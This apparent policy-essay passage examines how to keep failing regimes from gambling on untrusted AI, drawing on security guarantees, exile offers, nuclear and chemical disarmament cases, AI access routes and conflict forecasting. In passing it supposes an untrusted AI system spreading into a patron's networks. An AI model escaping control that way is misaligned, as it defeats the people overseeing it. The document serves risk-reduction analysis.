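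The perfect record of guarantees is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only six, and Walter counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee only if it brought peace, so for those forces success was part of the definition. One of the six successes is Lebanon's 1976 agreement, although most histories date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee deals that are likely to hold anyway. Twenty years later, Dwyer (2017) wrote in *Window for Peace* that still nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about.

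Later research supports a weaker claim. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found in 2004 that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, but that peace still lasts longer where they go. The guarantor may not need to be ready to fight, however. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary, and El Salvador's 1992 settlement lasted under a UN mission made up mostly of observers and police.

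According to Walter, a guarantee is believable only if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish a violation, and some visible commitment, such as troops already in place. Russia partly met these conditions on Syria's coast, where it had an air base. Thousands of Alawites took refuge at the base in March 2025, but Russia had not promised to protect the surrounding towns.

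A group that gives up an AI system it regards as its last defence would face the same danger as one that gives up its guns, so protection should arrive before the handover. Walter also notes that a guarantee cannot end a war that one side would rather continue, so one would not stop leaders from empowering an AI they believe will bring them victory.

### Autonomy and power-sharing

Outside troops eventually leave, so a threatened group also needs protection that outlasts them. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, argues that groups carry out their agreements when they get both a security guarantee and a share of power in the first postwar government.

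The agreement that ended Sudan's first civil war in 1972 relied mostly on autonomy. The south got its own regional government, enough tax revenue to run it, and half the positions in the army's southern command. Ethiopia's emperor added a personal promise that returning rebels would be safe, the weakest guarantee in Walter's data. The peace lasted 11 years, until Sudan's president dissolved the southern government and the war resumed. Eleven years may be long enough to take an untrusted AI system away from a group, but the group would have reason to want another if it lost its autonomy.

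The 1979 agreement on Zimbabwe's independence gave the white minority, about 3% of the population, a fifth of the seats in the lower house of parliament. They could also keep dual citizenship with Britain, so they could leave if the new government turned on them. This was close to an exile option for a whole group, and it was possible because the group was small and a rich country would take it in. Syria has perhaps two million Alawites, and no government has offered to take them all.

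Britain also sent a Commonwealth force of about 1,200, which left after the 1980 election. Three years later Mugabe's army began the massacres in western Zimbabwe, mostly of the Ndebele minority. The settlement had protected the white minority fairly well, but Ndebele civilians had no escape route and no foreign force to protect them.

### Protecting civilians and limiting war aims

Outsiders can sometimes protect a group without a peace agreement. In 1991 American, British and French forces set up a safe zone in northern Iraq for Kurds fleeing Saddam Hussein's army. Their aircraft patrolled the area until 2003, and the Kurds governed themselves throughout. But in Bosnia, the UN declared the town of Srebrenica a safe area and left only a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers to protect it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

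Larger peacekeeping missions seem to protect civilians better. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon found in 2013 that fewer civilians died in African civil wars when the UN had more soldiers and police in the country. Evacuation is quicker, but it can permanently remove a minority from a region, which may be what the minority's enemies want.

The winning side can also reduce a group's fear by limiting its war aims and announcing the limits before the other side is desperate. The evidence comes from individual cases. In January 1991 the United States told Iraq that it was fighting only to free Kuwait, but that it would seek to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq did not use them, though this may have been because it feared nuclear retaliation or could not use them effectively. President George H. W. Bush had also warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's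 oil fields, but Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells.

A government could make a similar promise about AI by pledging in advance to let the losing group keep its homes and local government, and saying which parts of the pledge depend on the group's leaders keeping AI away from weapons. The pledge of safety from massacre should be unconditional, because threatening to kill civilians for their leaders' choices would be a crime and would confirm the fear that leads the group to gamble on AI.

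### Would a different leader settle?

If the leader alone wants to fight on, removing that leader can end the gamble. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, and Germany surrendered about a week later. His successor, Karl Dönitz, was willing to surrender, unlike Hitler. But he shared the widespread fear of Soviet revenge, and he used that week to move as many soldiers and civilians as he could out of the Soviet army's reach.

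Biafra's leader, Emeka Ojukwu, flew to Côte d'Ivoire in January 1970, and his deputy surrendered within days. The general massacre the Igbo had feared did not follow. Among cases where a whole group feels threatened, this is the most encouraging one for exile. But Biafra's army was already collapsing, so the deputy may have had no choice. By then at least half a million people had died, mostly of hunger.

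Removing a leader helps less if the successor comes from the same group of frightened insiders. Zimbabwe's army forced Mugabe out in 2017, after he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa. Many senior officers saw the growing influence of Mugabe's wife as a threat to their own political and economic interests, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Mnangagwa vs Chiwenga* (2026). Mnangagwa and Chiwenga, who became president and vice-president, had both belonged to the group that kept Mugabe in office in 2008.

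### How often is the fear personal?

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many desperate gambles leaders took mainly to save themselves. Goemans's data record only what happened to leaders, so they don't show what leaders feared. Krcmaric's finding that culpable leaders fight longer wars suggests that personal fear matters for some of them, but not for how many. Walter's results don't separate a leader's fear for himself from his fear for his followers, because a rebel commander who disarms puts both at risk.

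The best evidence would be what leaders do when they are offered a safe way out, but such offers are rare and often secret, so a reliable count would be hard to make.

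## Keeping powerful AI from failing regimes: the lessons of weapons security

Denying a ruler access to powerful AI works whatever the ruler's motives are, whereas an offer of exile does little for one who fears for a people or a cause. Even partial denial lowers the gamble's chance of success (w in the earlier comparison). Governments have used the same approach against nuclear and chemical weapons in Kazakhstan, Libya and Syria. Those operations did not involve AI, so their lessons for AI are inferences.

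### Uranium in Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, four of the new states had nuclear weapons on their territory. The US Congress created a programme that year to help secure and dismantle them. It is usually known as Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Kazakhstan had more nuclear weapons than Britain or China, although it did not control them. President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to send them all to Russia, and the last warheads left in 1995.

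A metal plant in the Kazakh city of Ust-Kamenogorsk also held highly enriched uranium from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. According to the National Security Archive (2014), which published the declassified records, US officials believed Iran and Iraq were searching the region for bomb material. An American diplomat and an engineer inspected the uranium in March 1994, and Kazakhstan agreed to let the United States take it. That autumn a team of 31 Americans spent four weeks repacking it in 12-hour days, and in November two Air Force transport planes flew it to Delaware.

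The whole load weighed about 2,200 kg and contained roughly 600 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, according to an after-action report from DTRA, a US defence agency. Task & Purpose reports that this was enough for about 20 weapons. The security researcher Togzhan Kassenova, quoted in the same article, believes "fundamental trust" between the two governments made the operation possible.

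The Americans knew much less about Degelen Mountain, a former Soviet nuclear test site elsewhere in eastern Kazakhstan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Secrets of Semipalatinsk* reports that the United States paid to close the mountain's tunnels without fully realising what was inside. The tunnels held enough plutonium for more than a dozen bombs, and scrap metal scavengers came within yards of it. US officials suspected that the scavengers were construction crews who had earlier worked on securing the site, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013).

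Securing the plutonium took 17 years and $150 million. The Belfer Center's *New Report Reveals Details of U.S., Russian, Kazakh Collaboration* adds that Russia, wanting to protect its weapons secrets, did not reveal until 2005 that up to 100 kg more was still unsecured.

### Libya's chemical weapons

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi promised to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent and 1,390 tonnes of precursors, the ingredients for chemical weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* reports that the declaration left out some stocks. The government that replaced Gaddafi declared them in November 2011 and February 2012.

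Libya was slow to destroy its declared chemical stockpile, so Gaddafi still had roughly ten tonnes of mustard agent when the uprising began in 2011. He is not known to have used it, possibly because Libya had crushed more than 3,000 bombs in 2004 that were designed to carry chemical agents. He may also have feared the foreign reaction. If the lack of bombs did hold him back, removing part of a weapon was enough to stop a desperate ruler from using it.

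Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in 2014, but about 500 tonnes of precursors remained. They were stored some 200 km south of Sirte, where government forces were fighting the Islamic State group, according to The Local's *Libya's last chemical weapons reach Germany for destruction* (2016). Libya asked for help, and the UN Security Council endorsed a removal plan in July 2016. A Danish ship took the chemicals away on 30 August. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty banning such weapons, confirmed the chemicals' destruction in Germany in November 2017, almost 14 years after Gaddafi's promise.

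Muammar Gaddafi's fate may discourage other rulers from promising to disarm. In March 2011, days after Western air strikes on Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to leave the country defenceless.

### Syria's declared and hidden stocks

Bashar al-Assad gave up chemical weapons under threat. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States prepared to strike Syria. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) says that Syria agreed to hand over its stockpile under pressure from Washington and Moscow, to avoid the strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, during its civil war.

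Assad had not declared everything, and his air force used sarin again in 2017. Of the 26 problems inspectors found in his declaration, 19 remained unresolved in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall in December 2024, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. The head of the OPCW warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. Syria's new government let OPCW inspectors in, and they received information suggesting that there were more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Assad had declared (Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026)).

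In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical weapons that Syria had destroyed since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, reports that the country destroyed a first chemical missile in November.

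### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The successes in these three countries depended on five conditions: few sites, countable material, a cooperative government, money for staff, and speed.

The uranium in Ust-Kamenogorsk was all at one plant. Training the most capable AI models is also concentrated in a few places, because it takes enormous data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calculate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. But running a finished model takes far less computing power. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte, and can run on one or two servers with eight high-end chips each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics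 cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. A regime would still need a large data centre to run thousands of copies at once.

Inspectors could weigh uranium and count bombs, and once planes had flown the uranium out of Kazakhstan, the country no longer had it. Governments can also count AI chips, but a ruler could hand over a model's weights (the file of learned parameters) and keep a copy, and inspectors could not confirm that no copies remained.

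Kazakhstan cooperated because it wanted the uranium gone. Gaddafi and Assad cooperated only in part, and most of what they hid was found after they fell. A ruler who is relying on AI for survival will not help outsiders remove it. The cooperation therefore has to come from the governments that export chips and the companies that develop models and rent out computers, before the ruler gets the system.

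Nunn-Lugar's sponsors worried about people as much as material. In July 1994 the US embassy in Moscow reported that workers at two former Soviet weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months, and warned that this made theft more likely. Foreign governments funded a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists for civilian research. Paying AI specialists to stay away from a regime might work even better, because companies abroad want their skills (see *Amnesty for officials and soldiers who abandon a leader*). But it would not remove a model the regime already has.

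Removing the Kazakh uranium took about eight months from the first inspection, and removing Syria's declared chemicals took about nine months from the agreement. The ruler in the hypothetical civil war has three weeks. In that time, the only useful restrictions are those already in place or that a company or government can impose within hours.

### Four ways to get capable AI

A failing regime could buy or rent chips, use a model through its provider, obtain stolen weights, or download weights that a developer has published.

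| Route | Who can cut it off | How fast | How long the cut-off lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Exporting governments, chip sellers and cloud companies | Hours for rented computers, weeks or months for new deliveries, and not at all for chips already delivered | Until smugglers or another state supply more |
| Access through a provider | The provider, or the government that regulates it | Minutes, once the provider has identified the customer | Until the provider relents or the customer finds another |
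| Stolen or copied weights | The developer, by preventing the theft | Not at all after the theft | Until the first successful theft |
| Openly downloadable weights | The developer, or its government, before release | Not at all after release | Until the first release |

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to many other countries, including those under an American arms embargo. It has since changed the rules for China several times, and American prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling chips there. Export controls limit how much computing power a regime can build up over years, but they don't take away the servers it already has.

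A large data centre is easy to find and needs a great deal of electricity, so outsiders could cut its power or bomb it, as Israel bombed Syrian weapons sites. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. But that proposal concerns great powers with huge AI projects. A strike on a failing regime would destroy the computers but perhaps not the last copy of the model, and it could make the ruler more desperate.

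**Access through a provider.** Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on computers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. Both companies publish lists of the countries they serve, which have left out Iran, North Korea and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever they operate. Such rules work only if the provider knows who the customer is, and they also shut out civilians and opposition groups in excluded countries.

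A provider can act quickly once it knows who is using a service, but it may be slow to find out. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services, but the unit had reportedly already moved the data elsewhere. Although Israel is not a failing regime, a ruler facing defeat might also have time to find another provider.

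Governments also influence provider access. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its strongest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Provider access is also the only one of the four routes that outsiders can easily reopen. They could restore ordinary services to a country once its ruler had left, which they cannot credibly do with a model that anyone can download.

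Theft of a model's weights can't be undone, and the developer may not notice it because the original stays in place. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet protect their weights against the most capable states. A collapsing regime is unlikely to have spies that good. It would more probably get a stolen model from a friendly government or a criminal seller, so security at a few AI companies protects against many possible buyers. Staff may also leave a fallen regime with a copy. Stopping them protects against many buyers too, but it requires guarding the regime's own data centre in the confusion after its collapse.

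**Openly downloadable weights.** Anyone can use a published model without permission, and as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, its developer can no longer enforce any limits on it. The developer can withhold the weights only until they are released. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot offered that model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. For those 12 days, Moonshot could have refused a customer or cancelled the release.

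### How far downloadable models lag behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest existing systems is probably larger.

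Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity, where a regime might hope to strike its enemies' foreign backers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, based its estimate on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two other models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

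*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That is right for abilities that downloadable models already have, but a losing regime may need more than those to survive. Suppose a closed model released on 1 January is the first that could rescue one. If downloadable models trail closed ones by three to seven months, an equivalent arrives between April and August, and until then providers can keep that capability from a desperate ruler. Governments would have those months to arrange exits for the rulers most at risk.

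The delay also helps a regime's targets prepare. Anthropic gave an early hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that these organisations found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before a comparable downloadable model appeared about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making restricted releases look worthwhile. Still, a regime cannot use a weakness that defenders have repaired. A ruler may also gain little from an older model if their enemies have newer ones.

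### Could denial provoke an earlier gamble?

A ruler who expects to lose access to powerful AI may rush to use it. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its supply from America and had reserves for roughly two years. Its navy argued for going to war before the fuel ran out. Historians disagree about whether Japan would have attacked without the embargo, but the embargo gave its leaders a deadline.

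Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of becoming desperate within a year and then enlisting an untrusted AI system. Outsiders announce that they will cut off access in a month, which would halve that chance to 15%. But the announcement creates a 20% chance that the ruler enlists AI at once. The total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 32%, slightly worse than doing nothing. If the same cut-off comes without warning and does not provoke the ruler, the risk is 15%.

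A ruler who is not yet desperate might only stockpile chips and model weights. In 2023 Chinese technology companies ordered billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected tighter American controls. A ruler who did the same could still enlist AI later, so the restriction would have achieved little.

The planners of the Kazakh operation worried about a similar race. Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country* reports that they feared a leak would prompt terrorists or hostile states to go after the uranium first, or a worker to steal it. They kept the plan secret until the uranium reached the United States. A provider can similarly close an account without notice. Published rules such as export controls cannot be secret, but they can cover whole categories of customers and take effect long before any particular ruler is in danger, so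 they do not signal that time is running out. *Identifying desperate leaders in advance* covers the separate problem of deciding which regimes need closer attention.

The risk of provoking a ruler is a weaker objection to cutting off their access to AI when they have another way out. The Japanese government saw the American terms for restoring its oil supply, which included withdrawing from China, as humiliating. Outsiders who cut off a ruler's access to AI should have a tolerable exit offer ready the same day.

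### What if a patron supplies the AI?

One friendly government can undo everyone else's restrictions. If five governments each have an independent 10% chance of supplying a capable system, the ruler has a 41% chance of finding a supplier. To bring that below 10%, each government's chance has to fall to about 2%. China is one possible supplier, since the best downloadable models are Chinese. The United States is another, since it has far more computing power and, like China, has allied rulers it does not want to see fall.

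AI may also be easier to give than the troops that Russia refused to send Assad in December 2024. But patrons do not always want their clients to have dangerous weapons. In 2013 Russia helped to remove Assad's chemical weapons because keeping them risked an American attack that might have brought him down. A patron would have a more direct reason to withhold an untrusted AI system, because the system could spread into the patron's own networks. That reason is strongest for a patron that doubts its own models, and a government that has convinced itself its models are safe may feel no need for caution.

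Outsiders who cannot stop a patron from helping a ruler could still try to influence how it helps. In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the plant that the Americans had emptied in 1994, as part of a possible peace deal (RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*). A patron could likewise keep the AI model on its own servers and let the ruler use it remotely. Unlike a patron that handed over the weights, it could then see what the ruler was doing with the model and switch it off, at least while it still controlled the system.

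## Identifying desperate leaders in advance

Exit offers and limits on AI access work best before a ruler becomes desperate, so outsiders need to know early which leaders to worry about. These are leaders who are losing, have no acceptable exit and can get powerful AI. No known system forecasts that combination. Researchers forecast civil wars, coups and the removal of leaders, but this work helps only with the first condition, and applying its results to AI is an inference.

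Leaders who lose power irregularly may have little else in common. One widely used dataset puts the falls of Muammar Gaddafi, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali and Emil Boc in the same category, though only Gaddafi seems to have had nowhere to go. He fought on until rebels killed him, while Ben Ali found refuge in Saudi Arabia. Boc, a Romanian prime minister, resigned in 2012 after protests against austerity and won election as mayor of Cluj-Napoca four months later.

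The leader's own beliefs matter too. Nicolás Maduro was in great danger in late 2025 but reportedly thought the United States was bluffing, so a correct forecast of his fall would have identified a leader who did not yet feel desperate.

### Forecasting instability and the fall of leaders

Governments long relied on experts to judge which countries were at risk. Researchers began building statistical models because experts had a poor record of predicting major events, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The best-known early model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group with CIA funding. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) ranked countries by the risk that a civil war, a collapse of democracy or a mass killing would begin two years later. The model needed only four inputs: the type of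 regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority.

Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst using the model would have predicted instability each year from 1995 to 2004. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 happened in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. But there were also 233 false alarms in that fifth, so only about 7% of the warnings were right.

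The model is poorly suited to finding desperate rulers. It leaves out countries already in conflict, so it would exclude both the ruler in the hypothetical civil war and Bashar al-Assad in 2024. The riskiest regimes in the model were partial democracies with bitter factional politics, whose odds of instability were more than 30 times those of full autocracies like Gaddafi's and Assad's. The model has also become less accurate. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that its accuracy peaked in the years the original test covered, and that the Arab uprisings explain only part of the later decline.

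*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) came closer to the question by forecasting irregular changes of leader over the next six months. They combined seven models on themes such as protest, finance, tension inside the government and unrest in neighbouring countries. Their monthly data covered up to 168 countries and included 45 irregular changes between 2001 and 2014.

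Given one month with such a change and one without, the combined model assigned the first a higher risk 84% of the time. At Beger and colleagues' threshold, it caught only about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of one. The final test included just eight changes. The model classified 99.2% of the months in that test correctly, but always predicting "no change" would have scored 99.8%.

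Their forecast for April to September 2014 ranked Thailand fifth in the world, and the Thai army seized power on 22 May. But the paper put the risk there at 6%, and Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the team's blog, put it at about 9%. Ukraine had the highest risk, at 28%, so even the leaders at the top of the list were insecure rather than desperate. The forecasts were at least prompt. Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that in 2015 they issued new forecasts every month, within two weeks of the start of the period covered.

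The leading public system is VIEWS, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It forecasts battle deaths for each month up to three years ahead, using past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. According to PRIO (2025), its forecasts identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023.

Much of that success comes from the fact that wars tend to continue. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only past patterns of violence and did almost as well as the best VIEWS model over a 36-month period. Its forecasts separated dangerous places from safe ones very well, but only about 27% of its warnings were right, averaged over different thresholds. Sudden changes are harder to predict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) treats six months as the best horizon for a warning system and a year as probably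 too long to predict reliably how violence will change.

### Language models as forecasters

AI systems have become much better at forecasting since 2025. In the second quarter of that year, professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

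These tests mostly involve predicting whether something will happen, but mediators also need to know what a ruler would do if Russia offered asylum. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that experts think AI systems are probably still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast could mislead. Rulers who receive offers of exile may fall more often than others because mediators approach rulers who are already falling, not because the offers work.

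Language models may also be too slow to update their forecasts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites 2025 research in which language models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. Newer models may do better, but a forecaster with this fault would be of little use when a regime collapses within days.

Leader removal is also much rarer than many of the events in these tests. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests whether language models can predict a sharp rise in conflict deaths over the next 14 days, which happened in 21% of its main test cases. At the rate in Beger and colleagues' data, a country has an irregular change of leader in fewer than 1 in 1,000 two-week periods.

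### Why most warnings would be wrong

Suppose there are 160 states, and each year two of their leaders meet all three conditions. A warning system catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other leaders. On average, it flags 1.6 of the two desperate leaders and 15.8 of the other 158, so fewer than two of the roughly 17 leaders flagged are desperate.

| Warning system | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
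|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.6 | 15.8 | 9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Catches 25%, half of warnings right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The first row is close to the results of Goldstone and colleagues. The third is close to those of Beger and colleagues. A system like theirs would produce a short list but miss three out of four desperate leaders.

When only 9% of warnings are right, a response is worthwhile only if it does at least ten times as much good in a real case as it does harm in a false one. Quiet exit talks can meet that standard. A diplomat can ask a possible host whether it would accept a particular ruler, or keep a channel open to the ruler's family, and this does little harm if the ruler turns out to be secure. Early aid can also meet the standard. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) describes work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization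 to build conflict forecasts into a fund that would release money before a food crisis. After a false alarm, some of the money would go to a place that needed it less.

Cutting off a country's access to AI does not meet the standard. Suppose the leader in each of the 1.6 real cases has a 30% chance of recklessly enlisting AI, and a cut-off halves that chance. It would prevent 0.24 enlistments a year. If it also provoked just 2% of the 15.8 wrongly flagged leaders into enlisting AI, it would cause 0.32, more than it prevented. Hospitals and businesses in about 16 countries would also lose a service needlessly. General restrictions avoid this problem because they don't depend on a list of suspects (see *Keeping powerful AI from failing regimes*).

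Outsiders could get a better list by starting with the conditions that change slowly. A leader can start losing within days, but a lack of safe exits is often visible years earlier. Suppose 20 leaders have no acceptable exit and could get capable AI, and both real cases are among them. The same warning system would flag, on average, 1.6 real cases and 1.8 others, so nearly half of the warnings would be right. But the AI condition may rule out few states, because a regime can run a strong downloadable model on one or two servers.

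### How much warning was there of Assad's fall?

The rebel offensive that brought down Assad began on 27 November 2024 and surprised most observers. Damascus fell 11 days later. Al Majalla's *How the world got Syria wrong* says that stalled diplomacy had led governments to assume Assad would stay in power, while his regime was decaying from within. Snell (2024), writing during the offensive, recalled that for years people had called the war a "frozen conflict".

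None of the models described above was well suited to predicting Assad's fall. Goldstone and colleagues' method excludes countries already at war, and Beger and Ward's published forecasts date from 2014 and 2015. VIEWS covers Syria but predicts deaths, and much of Assad's army gave way without a long fight, so even an accurate forecast of deaths might have missed his fall.

Human forecasters also started late. On 30 November, eight days before Assad fell, a user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), a public forecasting site, proposed a question about his survival. On 5 December, three days before the fall, Metaculus opened its own question, *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024), and 29 forecasters together gave him a 70% chance of still being president at the end of the month.

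That forecast implied only a 30% chance that Assad would lose power within four weeks, but it was still a serious warning, because the average monthly risk for a country is about 0.2%. A government could reasonably have begun exit talks on that basis, though it would have had only three days for them before he fell. One question with 29 forecasters is weak evidence of how well people can predict such events.

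Some signs were visible earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Warning signs were there that Assad’s grip in Syria was faltering* (2024) points to low morale and absent allies, and notes that American intelligence agencies try to assess an army's "will to fight" but cannot do it precisely. These signs look clearer in hindsight, since Syrian soldiers had been poor for years without giving up.

The second condition was easier to see. After France issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023, mediators had at least a year to ask which countries would accept him. If they wait for an offensive before looking for a host, 11 days may not be enough, since Charles Taylor took about five weeks to leave even after he had an offer.

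### Signs to watch for

Researchers have tested some possible signs that a leader is about to lose power. No known study has tested signs that a leader lacks an exit or is about to enlist AI.

| Condition | Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | Protests and attacks by opponents | Tested: Beger and colleagues linked both to earlier removal |
| Losing | High inflation and low foreign reserves | Tested, but the financial model had under 1% of the weight in the combined forecast |
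| Losing | Lost territory, unpaid soldiers, allies who stay away | Suggested by Assad's fall, with no systematic test found |
| No acceptable exit | A new indictment, or a host that withdraws an offer | Fits research on exile and prosecution, but untested as a warning sign |
| No acceptable exit | Family and money moved abroad | Conjecture |
| Access to powerful AI | Sudden purchases of chips or rented computing power | Conjecture |
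| Access to powerful AI | Orders that let drones or cyber tools act without human approval | Conjecture |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A ruler who sends family and money abroad probably expects trouble but may also have found somewhere to go, as Assad had. It would be more worrying if the ruler's relatives tried to leave and no country would take them.

Purchases of computing power would produce many false alarms, because governments and companies everywhere are buying it. A purchase would be stronger evidence if the buyer was an army or security service, used intermediaries to hide its identity, and belonged to a country that was losing a war. Monitoring purchases would miss a regime that already had enough servers.

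### Forecasts that help to bring a regime down

A forecast that a regime is failing can make it fail. No study found for this topic measures how often this happens, but the earlier example of six commanders shows how it could. Suppose a well-known forecaster convinces them that the regime has a 35% chance of falling if they all stay, rather than 10%. Without any amnesty, the first commander now does better by leaving even if the others stay. The second then follows, and soon all six have gone. The forecast would look correct even if the true chance had been 10% when the forecast came out.

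Some people would welcome that result, but the ruler can anticipate it. After a public warning, the ruler might arrest officers who seem likely to leave, or give their work to an AI system that cannot desert. A warning meant to keep an insecure ruler from empowering untrusted AI could therefore push the ruler to do so.

VIEWS publishes its forecasts, which is reasonable for estimates of battle deaths by country. A list of desperate leaders would be far more provocative. Governments should keep it among the few people who arrange exits, and they should avoid sudden changes in behaviour that reveal who is on it. But outsiders cannot check the quality of a secret list. PRIO reports that it rarely learns how governments use even public forecasts.

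Keeping government forecasts secret will also help less as AI forecasting becomes cheap. A ruler or a nervous officer can already ask a commercial AI system how long the regime will last, and the answer may be about as good as a government's forecast.

Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If a warning leads to exit talks and the ruler leaves peacefully instead of enlisting an untrusted AI, it looks like a false alarm. Forecasters should therefore record what outsiders did after each warning as well as whether the ruler enlisted AI. Otherwise they may discard the signs that worked best.
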